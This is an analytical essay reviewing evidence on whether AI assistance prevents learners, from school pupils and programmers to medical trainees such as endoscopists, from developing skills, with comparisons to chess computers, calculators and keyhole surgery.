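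Contractor and Reyes calculate a mean effect of 0.19 across 14 other experiments on AI and learning, with a margin of error from 0.08 to 0.29. Any such average combines tutors that withhold answers with chatbots that supply them. A low average therefore wouldn't prove that AI fails to teach, and a school can't use the average to decide about a particular tool.

### What learners choose

In most of these trials, researchers chose what kind of help the learner would get. Outside a trial, a pupil whose AI tutor replies with a question can open another chatbot and get the answer. If most pupils do this, never-skilling will happen even though good tutors exist.

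In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, a 2026 experiment on programming assistants, 132 students worked with versions that either gave direct help or asked Socratic questions, and 20 of the students used another chatbot during the experiment. The rate was highest with one of the questioning versions, at 23% (7 of 30 students), compared with 9% to 15% for the others, but a difference of that size could be chance. Another questioning version couldn't see the problem the student was working on. Students sent it about 11 messages per problem, compared with 4 or 5 for the rest, so being taught this way can take a lot of patience.

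AI help that builds skill can also be unpleasant. *An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes* (2026) compared high school students using AI as a tutor, as a collaborator and as a solver. In tutor mode, students did more of the thinking themselves, but observers also saw more signs of stress than in the other two modes. This effort makes a tutor useful, but it may also be why students avoid using one.

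Evidence from real courses is mixed. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) analysed 142,526 messages from cybersecurity students to an AI tutor. Students asked the tutor to check or fix their work in 34.7% of the messages, the largest share, and to code a solution in 17.2%. The programmers who had AI repeatedly check and fix their code learned the least about Trio, though checking can be a good use of a tutor. Over the semester, 57.3% of the students stopped using the tutor or used it less.

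*Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) studied a course chatbot with general, homework and practice modes. Students held 53.79% of their conversations in homework mode and made little use of practice mode. The software prompted students to switch to homework mode when they asked about homework but had no similar prompt for practice mode, so the difference in use is weaker evidence of what students wanted.

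Students also behave differently with different tools. In *Comparing the Impact of Pedagogy-Informed Custom and General-Purpose GAI Chatbots* (2026), students solving science problems with a general chatbot often made direct requests, such as pasting in the question. With a chatbot designed for teaching, nearly all of them followed its guided steps. Pupils using GPT Tutor also gradually stopped asking it for answers. Both findings suggest that students ask for answers partly because the tool allows it.

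Learners don't always ask AI for answers when they can. In the essay experiment, students with access to ChatGPT could use it however they liked; 56% asked it to explain concepts, and 29% had it draft text. But they worked under supervision, and each correct test answer earned them a ticket in a prize draw. More of them might have had ChatGPT write the essay if they had been at home and only had to hand in the finished text. Surveys would understate this use, since only 17% admitted to the drafting recorded in the logs.

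The objection is strongest where learners work unsupervised and earn credit for the finished work, as they do with most homework. A better tutor won't change that by itself. A school could have pupils do some of their practice in class, where it controls which tool they use, and count only unassisted tests towards the grade. Pupils could still copy their homework, but they would no longer get marks for it.

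## Medical trainees who learn with AI

Nobody has shown that AI stops medical trainees from becoming competent. Tsim and colleagues found no direct evidence of this in August 2026, and articles published since haven't provided any. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, and the doctors in it were experienced. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant*, from the same month, collects surveys showing that medical students use AI a great deal. In one of them, from Austria, 80% of 438 students had used it for their studies. The paper notes that such figures aren't direct evidence of impaired reasoning.

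Evidence is lacking mainly because hardly anyone has run a suitable study. One study of six doctors comes close, and its result points away from never-skilling.

### Experienced endoscopists in Poland

The study of lost skill concerns colonoscopy. In this examination, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Detection software analyzes the camera's video and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth.

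Four Polish centres installed this software at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. It left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change, when the doctors were still getting used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average.

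The endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795) before the software arrived and 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. The confidence interval for this 6-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The main objection to the study is that the patients before and after were not the same. The later patients were slightly younger (a median of 59, compared with 62) and more of them were men (45%, compared with 38%). Adenomas were more common in older patients and in men, so these differences would push the detection rate in opposite directions. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower. But Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford, thinks other differences between the patients probably remain. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou also points out that the study doesn't report how long the doctors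 spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The study covered only three months before and three months after, so the fall could also reflect the season or a trend that had already begun.

In comments published by The Hospitalist, the researchers said that detection rates fell more in centres where they had started higher. They took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected, but some of the difference may be due to chance. A centre that happened to find an unusually large number of adenomas in one three-month period would probably find fewer in the next, with or without AI.

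If the fall is real, it is deskilling, because these doctors could already find adenomas and their earlier examinations provide the baseline. It doesn't show whether a beginner who trained with the software would have learned to find them. Even "deskilling" may be too strong, because three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades, and Budzyń and colleagues describe a negative effect on behaviour. They cite an experiment in which people moved their eyes less when watching colonoscopy videos with detection software on. A doctor who is used to waiting for the software's box may search the screen less on days without it, and she could start searching again once she noticed.

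### Trainee endoscopists

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, studied six new endoscopists at a single Polish centre, three of whom had trained with detection software and three without. All six had completed at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers looked at the first 1,000 colonoscopies each doctor did after training, all without AI.

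The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of these examinations, and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also found more sessile lesions, which are flatter and easier to miss (12.5%, compared with 7.1%). International guidelines set a minimum adenoma detection rate of 25%. Both groups were competent by that measure, whereas never-skilling would have left the AI-trained doctors below the minimum. They had trained with the same Olympus software that the experienced doctors in the other Polish study used.

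The result is encouraging but fragile. Orzeszko and colleagues compared two groups of 3,000 patients, which makes the difference look very certain, with a likely range of 2.9 to 7.6 points. But the training differed between doctors, and there were only three doctors in each group. Trainees' detection rates vary widely, from 14% to 36% in earlier studies that the article cites. If doctors' true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the averages of two groups of three would typically differ by about 4 points by chance, so a gap of 5 points would not be surprising. The six doctors were also not assigned to their training at random, and they had different mentors.

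Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the software acted like a mentor. Its frequent alerts, including false ones, made trainees stop and check, and the trainees may have kept the habit of looking carefully. The AI-trained doctors did spend about a minute longer on the part of the examination in which they search the bowel, although the time was missing for 38% of patients.

This kind of help also leaves the trainee much of the work. The software can mark only what is on the screen, so she still has to steer the camera, bring the bowel wall into view and decide whether a marked area is a growth or a fold. A chatbot that lists diagnoses leaves her far less to do, so the colonoscopy result doesn't show that trainees could safely learn diagnosis from one.

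*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 endoscopists as they performed colonoscopies before AI software was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed. Seven were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of 5 millimetres or more.

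| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors clearly found more polyps while they had AI, but the study doesn't clearly show that they kept any of this gain afterwards. Their average detection rate in the last phase suggests that they kept more than half of it, but that average is misleading. Three of the seven doctors did only 14 to 25 examinations each in that phase, and their detection rates were lower than most of their colleagues', so the doctors who found more polyps count for more in the average. When the analysis takes account of which doctor did each examination, the odds of finding a polyp after AI are 1.03 times the odds before it, with a margin of error from 0.79 to 1.34. Starting from a detection rate of 31.9%, that range allows anything from a fall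 to 27% to a rise to 39%.

Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors neither gained nor lost skill, but this doesn't establish whether AI kept them from learning. About 17 months passed between the first phase and the last, and inexperienced doctors might be expected to improve in that time. If similar doctors without AI would have risen to 38%, then the doctors who stayed at 32% learned less than they would have without it. They lost nothing if detection rates usually level off after a doctor's first few hundred examinations, as some earlier research suggests. The trial can't show which explanation is right because it had no group of inexperienced doctors who went without AI throughout.

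The Norwegian results for experienced doctors also differ from the Polish ones. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that the Polish fall, if real, might be temporary. The Norwegian estimate is also uncertain enough that a modest fall remains possible.

Other trials compare trainees with and without AI but never test the AI group without it. In *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice*, a randomised trial, less experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 42% of examinations with AI and 27% without it, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Orzeszko and colleagues cite another study in which trainees using AI detected adenomas about as often as experts (38% and 40%). These results reflect performance with AI, so they don't show what the trainees learned.

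### Diagnosis, image reading and simulated surgery

The evidence on diagnosis is weaker. In the randomised trial mentioned earlier, by Teng and colleagues (2026), misleading AI explanations made medical students less accurate. Tsim and colleagues call this direct evidence of mis-skilling, but they report no later test without AI, which would be needed to show mis-skilling.

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* reports a similar experiment with practising doctors as well as students. They diagnosed ear infections from photographs of eardrums, sometimes with advice that supposedly came from an AI. Correct advice made them more accurate and incorrect advice made them less accurate. The least experienced doctors gained the most from the advice. The most experienced also gained, and the incorrect advice didn't mislead them. This fits the worry that people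 need the skill themselves to resist an AI's errors, but experienced doctors differ from students in many ways besides skill. The results also concern diagnoses made while the advice was visible.

Radiology residents in Brescia made fewer errors when they had an AI's scores. Cottingham presents this as seeming to contradict the fall in Polish doctors' performance, but those doctors were working without AI, so both results could be true of the same person.

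*AI In Dental Education* describes a systematic review of software that helps dental students find tooth decay on X-rays. Students sometimes detected more decay with the software, but the review found little evidence that they learned anything lasting.

Surgical simulators test learning better, because the AI can coach between attempts while the student does the operating. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction on Learning Simulated Surgical Skills Among Medical Students* (Fazlollahi et al., 2022), 70 students practised removing a brain tumour in virtual reality. One group got feedback from an AI tutor after each attempt, another got remote instruction from an expert, and a third got no feedback. The AI-tutored students scored higher on an automated measure of expertise than either other group. All the students also did a final, more realistic operation without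 feedback, but it took place in the same session, so the trial can't show how much they retained.

A 2023 follow-up by the same team, *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies in Simulation Training*, found a drawback to the AI tutoring. The tutor had coached students on four measures. Compared with students who had no feedback, the tutored students removed less healthy tissue, which was one aim of the training. But they also moved their main hand more slowly and took longer to remove the tumour, and in both respects they became less like expert surgeons.

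The students learned what the tutor measured but got worse at something it didn't measure. This is neither never-skilling nor mis-skilling in the usual sense, because they did practise and didn't copy an AI's mistakes. A human instructor might have noticed a student becoming slow and hesitant. But slower movement may also be a sensible stage for a beginner learning to be careful, and one session can't show whether the slowness would have lasted.

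### How supervisors could respond

Tsim and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of graduate medical trainees in which 85.5% used AI tools for clinical decisions, writing or research, and 97.1% had received no formal instruction in how to use them. One response is to change what happens when a trainee brings a supervisor an AI-assisted answer.

Abdulnour and colleagues proposed a method for this conversation, called DEFT-AI, in their 2025 article on supervising learners. Suppose a trainee has seen a patient with chest pain and asked a chatbot for the likely causes. The supervisor takes her through five steps:

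1. **Diagnosis and discussion.** The trainee gives her own assessment and explains how she used the AI, including what she asked it and what it answered.
2. **Evidence.** She says which findings support or contradict the diagnosis, and what reason she has to trust the AI on a question like this.
3. **Feedback.** The supervisor tells her where her reasoning was sound and where it had gaps.
4. **Teaching.** The supervisor explains whatever she was missing, about chest pain or about AI.
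5. **Recommendation.** They agree how she should use AI for similar cases, for instance only after writing her own list of causes.

The second step is the most revealing, because a trainee who copied a correct answer will struggle to say what would have made it wrong. Tsim and colleagues describe a resident whose AI-written note was flawless. A supervisor who had only read the note would have had no reason to worry, but the resident had trouble explaining its reasoning when asked.

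DEFT-AI is guidance for teachers, and no trial has shown that it prevents never-skilling. It depends on the supervisor knowing that the trainee used AI and having time to ask questions. It starts after the trainee has seen the AI's answer, so it may correct her reasoning without giving her practice at making a first attempt.

### Training in phases

Ke and colleagues want students to make that first attempt for some time before AI enters their clinical work. They propose three phases:

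1. **Reason alone.** Students learn to make diagnoses and justify treatment themselves. In the version that *AI In Dental Education* adapts for dentists, they can still use AI as a study aid, but not to do the reasoning they are supposed to learn. Examiners test them with oral questions and with image-reading tasks on which the AI is off.
2. **Correct the AI.** Teachers introduce AI through exercises in which students look for its errors and fix them.
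3. **Work with AI.** Students use it with patients under supervision and learn when to rely on it and when to rely on themselves.

The order makes sense, because a student who can't diagnose chest pain would have trouble finding the mistake in an AI's diagnosis. *Flight rules for clinical AI* similarly suggests restricting access to clinical AI until trainees have basic competence, then tracking their skills over the following years.

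The second phase may be harder than it sounds. *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* cites research by Waldock and colleagues in which medical students identified AI errors with only 56% accuracy, even after specific training. If they were judging whether each answer was right or wrong, guessing would have scored about 50%. Students doing an exercise also know that there are errors to find. They are likely to look less hard in a clinic, where most of the AI's answers are right. *Flight rules for clinical AI* proposes simulations in which the AI fails and unannounced "surprise breaks" in which it becomes unavailable. These would be closer to real conditions than a worksheet of known mistakes.

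It is also unclear when the first phase should end. If a school sets a date, some students will get AI before they are ready and others will wait longer than they need to. If it sets a test, it has to decide which skills to cover, since a student may be good at reading chest X-rays but bad at planning treatment. Keeping all AI from beginners might also deprive them of some useful help. In the colonoscopy study, the three doctors who trained with detection software became at least as good at working without it as the three who trained without it.

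### Deciding task by task

Tsim and colleagues therefore want the decision to depend on the task and the learner. Their SCAN scheme sorts each task into one of four zones.

| Zone | What the learner brings | Who does the thinking | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | No knowledge of the task | AI | A first-week student gets a list of diagnoses for unfamiliar symptoms |
| Aid | Some knowledge | The learner, with suggestions from AI | A third-year student questions AI suggestions about a patient with chest pain |
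| Complement | Expertise | Both, with the learner responsible | A senior resident has AI draft a complex discharge plan and checks it |
| Non-Negotiable | A need for human guidance | The learner, with a human expert | A judgement that AI can't make, or a skill too important to hand over |

As a student learns, a task should move from Substitute to Aid and then to Complement. The two routes to never-skilling described earlier correspond to treating an Aid task as a Substitute task and never moving a task out of Substitute. The supervisor's job is to ask why the student put a task in a particular zone, and to check whether the student can reconstruct the reasoning behind the AI's output and say how it might fail. Tsim and colleagues also suggest that students keep a log of their decisions before, during and after using AI.

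This is more precise than a single rule for a whole year group, because a student could use AI for one task while still learning another without it. But the precision is only useful if people can classify tasks reliably, and the paper's examples suggest this will be hard. It puts a first-week student's list of diagnoses in the Substitute zone, where AI does the work. It later says that a second-year student on her first day in an emergency department should make such a list for chest pain without AI, as a Non-Negotiable task. Both students are beginners facing a problem they know little about, but only the first is allowed to get the list from AI.

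Students are also badly placed to classify their own tasks. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students in which between 95% and 98% overestimated how well they had done with simulated patients. They accept that SCAN is untested and that beginners may lack the self-knowledge it requires, so supervisors would have to help at first. A school might combine the two approaches by training everyone without AI at the start and making decisions about particular tasks later. Tsim and colleagues suggest something similar.

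### Starting late or starting early

Nan Liu, one of Ke's co-authors, told Cottingham that students "must demonstrate that they can reason independently" before they use AI as a clinical tool. Laurah Turner's medical school in Cincinnati, by contrast, now sets AI-based exercises from first-year science courses through to clinical placements. Her team had its first AI application ready for students in autumn 2022.

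Liu and Turner partly agree. Liu wants to delay AI that does clinical work, but he values AI that gives students more cases and instant feedback. Turner agrees that AI can cause harm when it substitutes for mental effort. When students at her school began handing in reflective essays written by ChatGPT, she adapted an AI coach to take them through the reflection step by step instead of banning AI from the assignment. She is still reviewing the results. Liu could accept a coach like that in the first phase.

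Views still differ on what to do while the evidence is missing. The case for delay is that a student who never learns basic reasoning may not notice, and her patients would suffer the consequences. By contrast, a student who starts using clinical AI two years late loses little, because the tools will have changed by then anyway. The case for starting early is that students already have chatbots on their phones, so if a school offers no AI in the first year, many will use ordinary chatbots without guidance rather than reason alone.

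The better choice probably depends on what a school can control. It can delay AI use in a reading room or on an endoscope by switching off the software, although the evidence from trainee endoscopists gives little reason to insist on this. Delay is easier to justify for diagnosis and treatment planning, where AI can supply the whole answer, but the school can't stop students from using a chatbot at home. It can still require them to reason aloud in front of a teacher before they consult anything. *Deskilling dilemma* recommends scheduled practice sessions without digital aids, in which trainees are allowed to be slow.

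### A trial of early and late AI

A randomised trial could settle much of this. It would randomly assign new radiology residents to two groups. One group would read scans with AI from the first day, and the other would read without it for 18 months and then get the same software. Both groups would read a fresh set of scans without AI every six months, again just before they start to work unsupervised, and once more a few years later.

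The scores would distinguish between outcomes that current studies cannot tell apart. If the early group scored lower at 18 months but caught up by the end of training, AI would only have delayed the skill. If more of the early group than the late group were still below the pass mark when they began unsupervised work, that would be never-skilling. If the early group did better throughout, the result from the six endoscopists would look less like luck. The late group's scores after 18 months would show whether people who had learned without AI began to lose the skill once they had access to AI. Each test should also include scans that the software is known to misread, to check for mis-skilling.

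The trial would have to be large. If 90 in 100 residents became competent when AI came late and 80 in 100 when it came early, researchers would need about 200 residents in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Residents in the same hospital share teachers and may share passwords, so it would be safer to assign whole hospitals to early or late AI. But residents who train together also tend to be alike, so each one adds less information. With ten residents per hospital and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, the total would rise from about 400 to 570, in 57 hospitals.

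Standard test cases would be a better measure than results from ordinary patients. An endoscopist whose true detection rate is 30% could easily find adenomas in as few as 21 or as many as 39 of her next 100 patients. A set of recorded cases with known answers removes the chance variation in which patients she sees, though it can't test how well she handles the camera.

The first ethical objection is that patients of the late group would miss the benefits of AI. In colonoscopy, a review of 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with detection software and 36.7% without it. A hospital could avoid most of this harm if residents committed to an answer first and the supervisor then saw the AI's marks before anyone acted on it. It is also unclear how much the extra detection benefits patients. In 2025, the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation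 for or against the software because the evidence on its long-term effects, such as preventing cancer deaths, was so weak. Zhou's own unit tried it for three months, found no clear improvement and stopped. While good hospitals still work both with and without AI, it is reasonable to assign trainees to either. That will become harder to justify if AI becomes the accepted standard of care.

The second objection is that, if the worry about never-skilling is right, the early group will finish its training less able than it should have been. Junior doctors may also find it hard to refuse a trial that their own supervisors are running. The researchers could let any resident leave without giving a reason, have an independent committee review the test scores every six months, and promise extra practice without AI to anyone who falls behind. The researchers could also use that practice to measure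 how quickly people can make up a missed skill.

The practical problems may be worse. Residents in the late group could use chatbots on their own, which would make the two groups more alike and hide any harm, so it makes sense to start with scans or colonoscopy, where the hospital controls the software. The software would change several times over five years, so the trial would compare two policies, AI early and AI late, and would provide little evidence about any one product. Some residents would move away or drop out, and if the weaker ones left the early group more often, its final scores would be misleadingly high.

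Hospitals that already plan to buy the software could run a cheaper trial. They rarely install it everywhere at once, so they could randomly choose which training programmes get it first and use those that wait a year or two as the comparison group. The tests would be the main added cost.

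## Long-run evidence from people trained with machines

No trial has followed trainees through years of learning with AI, but other groups have trained with machines for years and then performed without them. Their records are relevant to the third premise of the argument about future evaluators, that nothing later closes the gap. If these groups did well on their own, either no gap opened or something closed it.

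### Programmers who compete without AI

Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied people who use Codeforces, a website where programmers practise on puzzles and enter timed contests without supervision. Codeforces has banned AI in its contests since September 2024, but it can't check whether people comply. Some users also reach the in-person finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), which is for university teams of three, or the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), which is for individuals. Finalists can't bring their own devices or get outside help, so they have to work without AI.

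Yao followed 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025, of whom 2,480 had reached one of these finals. They fall into three groups by the date of their first rated contest. The pre-AI group started between 2015 and 2018, the middle group started between then and June 2021, when the coding assistant GitHub Copilot appeared, and the AI-era group started after that. Some of the AI-era group may have learned to program before they began competing.

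Codeforces doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao inferred AI use from three habits programmers show when practicing: solving more problems on the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per solved problem, and resubmitting less often within half an hour of a failure. Programmers who submit AI's code often succeed at once and may not know how to fix it if it fails, while those who write their own typically submit it, find a bug and try again. Yao combined the three habits, with roughly equal weight, into a score called the AI-prompt signature.

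This score is the weakest part of the study, because it may not measure AI use. A careful programmer who tests her code before submitting it would also score high. After ChatGPT's release, the AI-era group's first-attempt success rate rose by 5.9 percentage points more than the pre-AI group's. But the middle group, who began competing before either product existed, looked the same as the AI-era group at the same stage of their careers. The difference from the pre-AI group was also largest on fairly hard problems, where Yao expects AI to help least, and absent on the easiest. Yao therefore doesn't attribute the change to AI.

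Yao then tested whether the signature predicted how much people's contest ratings rose after ChatGPT's release:

rating gain = constant + *b* × signature + *c* × earlier rating

Among the 5,283 users in this analysis who had never reached the finals, *b* was −12.2. A user whose signature was one standard deviation above average gained about 18 fewer points, compared with an average gain of about 300. Among the 1,407 finalists, *b* was −2.4, with a margin of error from −10.9 to 6.1, so the signature may not have mattered. The difference in *b* between the two groups is only just statistically significant.

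The figures by starting date fit an AI-based explanation better than the signature does. Among users who had never reached the finals, *b* was −3.8 for the pre-AI group, −10.7 for the middle group and −23.1 for the AI-era group. Yao's explanation is that some people use AI to practise better and others use it instead of practising, and that the qualifying rounds remove those who don't practise.

Contestants could use AI in the Codeforces contests too, so those ratings don't measure unassisted performance, but the ICPC finals results do. Yao analysed the results of 444 finalists from 2023 to 2025 and found that, in the AI-era group, people whose practice had moved further towards the AI-prompt signature did better. A shift one standard deviation larger was associated with solving about 0.16 more problems, compared with an average of 4.8. That result depends on only 67 people, who share their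 scores with their teammates, and it could be due to chance under a more conservative calculation. The IOI results are in the same direction but too uncertain to add much evidence.

Yao concludes that the same style of practice goes with worse results in open contests and better results in the ICPC, where a qualifying round has screened people. But the open-contest result is based on how high a person's signature was, while the ICPC result is based on how much it had changed. Yao also looked at the change in the open contests, and it didn't predict rating gains. On that shared measure, there is no clear relationship in open contests and a weak positive one in the ICPC.

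### Who is missing from the programming data

Anyone who reaches the finals has shown that she can program without AI, so she can't be a case of never-skilling. Suppose 1,000 promising students start with AI, 900 never learn to solve hard problems alone, and 100 reach the finals. An analysis of finalists would include only those 100 and miss the other 900. The number of finalists wouldn't fall either, because the organisers fill the places with whoever does best in qualifying.

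The comparison group has a similar gap. Among users who hadn't reached the finals, Yao included only those whose rating had ever been 1,400 or higher. That excludes people who never became moderately good, who are the most important people to include in a study of never-skilling.

Yao also had to exclude people with too little practice after ChatGPT's release to give a reliable signature, which removed 43% of the finalists and 34% of the others. With a looser rule, the signature predicted smaller gains among finalists too, by 7.5 points per unit. After adjusting for the uneven exclusions, Yao estimates that the true difference between the groups could be anywhere from almost nothing to 12 points.

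Yao's study suggests that people who started competing after AI coding tools appeared can reach the finals and solve hard problems there on their own. The AI-era finalists solved fewer problems than the pre-AI group (an average of 4.8, compared with 5.9), but they had been competing for about half as long. Yao acknowledges that the study doesn't establish that AI-era training does any long-run harm.

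A contest without AI could help with never-skilling in two ways. It could identify people who had practised properly anyway, which would help employers find them but wouldn't increase their number. It could also lead more people to practise properly because they knew the contest was coming. Yao's data fit both explanations, but only the second could help close the gap.

### Chess players and their computers

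The record is longer in chess, where players have trained with machines for almost fifty years and still compete without them in tournaments. The first chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but didn't reach the Soviet Union until about 1989. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) compares players in the two regions using more than 500,000 tournament games.

Before 1977, Western and Soviet players' ratings followed the same trend. Western players pulled ahead while only they had chess computers, and Soviet players caught up after 1989. On average, access to a computer raised a player's rating by about 11 points. That would raise the player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to about 51.6%, counting a draw as half a win. Yao cites the gain as 11 points a year, but Gaessler and Piezunka estimated a one-time gain.

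The gain was mainly among players weaker than the best computer on sale. It was also larger in countries with fewer chess events, so the computers probably substituted for human opponents who were hard to find. They were an imperfect substitute because they rarely made the careless mistakes that people make, and players with access to them were less successful at turning an opponent's blunder into a win.

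So years of training with a machine don't have to weaken what people can do alone. But the study measured where players lived, not whether they used a computer, and the two regions differed in many other ways. Most of the players also had ratings above about 1,800, compared with about 800 for a novice, so they were already skilled before their ratings could show any benefit from a computer.

These machines were also opponents, so a player still had to choose every move herself, which is the skill tournaments test. Modern chess programs can choose moves for her, and studies of that kind of help have had less encouraging results.

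In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) analysed more than five years of data from 52,000 people on the chess website Lichess. After a game, players can ask an AI to rate each move and show what the best one would have been. Players who asked for this feedback seemed to improve more, but the advantage disappeared once Riedl and Bogert accounted for motivation. On average, the feedback had no effect on learning.

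Stronger players used the feedback more often and learned more from it, so it widened the gap between strong and weak players. The chess computers of the 1980s had narrowed that gap, perhaps because a computer opponent makes a weak player practise, whereas a list of better moves helps only if she studies it. Professional Go players also seem to have needed more than the moves themselves to improve. According to *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), they didn't change their strategy after watching the program AlphaGo beat a top player. They began to make better decisions only after open-source programs gave them some insight into the AI's reasoning.

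The Lichess players saw the AI's moves after they had played their own. Solutions that learners can request while they train seem to harm learning more. *Research platform overview* describes a 12-week experiment with more than 200 chess-club students, all of whom got automatic tips from an AI. The group that could also ask it for solutions improved by 30%, while the other group improved by 64%, according to Knowledge at Wharton. INSEAD Knowledge reports that the students knew they were relying on the AI too much but still used it more and more.

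This result suggests that people won't necessarily practise properly just because they know an unassisted test is coming. Members of a chess club know that they will play without help. The Turkish pupils were also practising for a graded exam that they would take without AI, and many still asked the chatbot for answers.

### School calculators

People who think worries about AI are overblown often compare it with the calculator, which schools once feared and then accepted. Studies of calculators mostly compare classes that used them in lessons with classes that didn't. As with AI, the results depend heavily on whether pupils had the machine during the test.

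*The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, an early review of 34 studies, found that calculators improved computation, especially when pupils could also use them in the test. Some of this gain may therefore have been only in how well pupils computed with a calculator. The review found little evidence that calculators improved pupils' understanding of concepts.

A larger meta-analysis by Hembree and Dessart in 1986 is more informative about unassisted performance, because many of its studies tested pupils without calculators. In most school years, average pupils who had used calculators did better at both computation and problem-solving than those who hadn't. The exception was fourth grade, when pupils are about nine or ten, where those who had used calculators were slightly worse at computation, though still better at problem-solving. In 2003, Ellington pooled 54 studies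 and found that skills improved when calculators were part of both teaching and testing. When the tests excluded calculators, the results were mixed but showed no overall harm.

The fourth-grade result makes sense if a calculator does harm only when it replaces the step a pupil is meant to learn. A nine-year-old is still learning arithmetic, while a sixteen-year-old solving equations has usually learned it already. An experiment by Rittle-Johnson and Kmicikewycz supports this (Vanderbilt University, 2008). Pupils who knew few multiplication facts did better on later tests if they had worked out the answers without a calculator. For pupils who already knew their facts well, the calculator did no harm.

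The calculator is therefore a weaker counterexample than it appears. Schools avoided most of the harm because they usually taught arithmetic by hand first, and because calculators left the rest of mathematics to the pupil. A pupil working out how many 52-seat buses 430 people need can use a calculator to divide 430 by 52 and get 8.27, but she still has to know to divide and to round up to nine. A chatbot can do all of this from a photo of the question.

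Most of these studies also tested pupils after a limited period of teaching, so they can't show how well adults do arithmetic after decades of using calculators.

### Surgeons trained in keyhole operations

Keyhole surgery differs from the other cases because it reduced practice in an older skill without taking over any of the thinking. The surgeon works through small cuts, using a camera and long instruments. In the early 1990s it became the standard way to remove a gallbladder, according to *Laparoscopic cholecystectomy performed by general surgery residents*.

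Later trainees have done far fewer open gallbladder removals. *Impact of a Simulated Laparoscopic Training Program* counted the operations of 28 residents who graduated from one three-year programme between 2012 and 2015. They averaged 117 keyhole gallbladder removals and 25 open ones. They also averaged 35 keyhole appendix removals and 91 open ones, so they still had plenty of practice at opening an abdomen.

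Specialties have also changed at different times. *Case Log Trends of Graduating Obstetrics and Gynecology Residents* found that American trainees did about as many hysterectomies (removals of the womb) in 2024 as in 2018, but more by keyhole surgery and fewer by open abdominal or vaginal surgery.

These figures count how much practice trainees get. None of the three papers measures what happens to patients when a surgeon with little open experience has to switch to an open operation partway through. Twenty-five open gallbladder removals may be enough preparation for that, or far too few. The remaining open cases are also probably harder than average, because surgeons tend to use the keyhole method for straightforward ones, so trainees may get few easy open operations to learn on.

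Surgeons can at least see the shift from open to keyhole operations as it happens, because the body that accredits American residency programmes collects every trainee's case numbers for both. Radiology programmes could similarly record how many scans each resident has read without AI. They would then notice if residents had stopped practising without it, even if their reports were as good as ever.

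### Conditions that differed

The table compares the cases on four conditions that could explain why some machines did little harm.

| Case | Did learners still do the essential step? | Did anyone test them without the machine? | What did the machine do? | Was the old skill still needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess against a computer | Yes | Yes, in every tournament game | Played the other side | Yes, under tournament rules |
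| Chess with solutions on request | Often not | Yes | Chose the move | Yes, under tournament rules |
| Calculators | Yes, except when learning arithmetic | In some exams | One step | Partly |
| Keyhole surgery | Yes, for the new method | Not routinely | None of the thinking | Sometimes, when keyhole surgery failed |
| Programming with AI | It varied | At the ICPC and IOI finals | Up to the whole task | Yes, in contests |

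The first condition seems to matter most. The two chess cases have the same rules and the same kind of unassisted games, but learners progressed much more slowly when they could ask for the solution, so a test without the machine doesn't guarantee that people will practise for it.

An unassisted test is probably necessary for closing the gap, but not enough by itself. It reveals who hasn't practised and gives teachers and employers a reason to act. Without one, even a large gap could go unnoticed for years.

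The last condition depends partly on the rules that people choose. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same chess players in ordinary tournaments, tournaments where people play with the help of a program, and tournaments between programs, and found that adopting AI made players' traditional abilities obsolete as a source of competitive advantage. Unassisted skill still wins ordinary tournaments because they ban programs. It is a separate question whether it matters if people abandon a skill that no longer gives an advantage.

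### Whether education will adapt again

Past experience gives some reason for optimism. Chess players improved with computers, most pupils learned mathematics with calculators, and surgeons reorganised their training around a new method. In each case, teachers or officials kept some of the old practice or tests. Universities are now discussing similar measures for AI. Yao cites an August 2026 report in which a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recommends supervised exams, oral exams and portfolios of work from across the semester.

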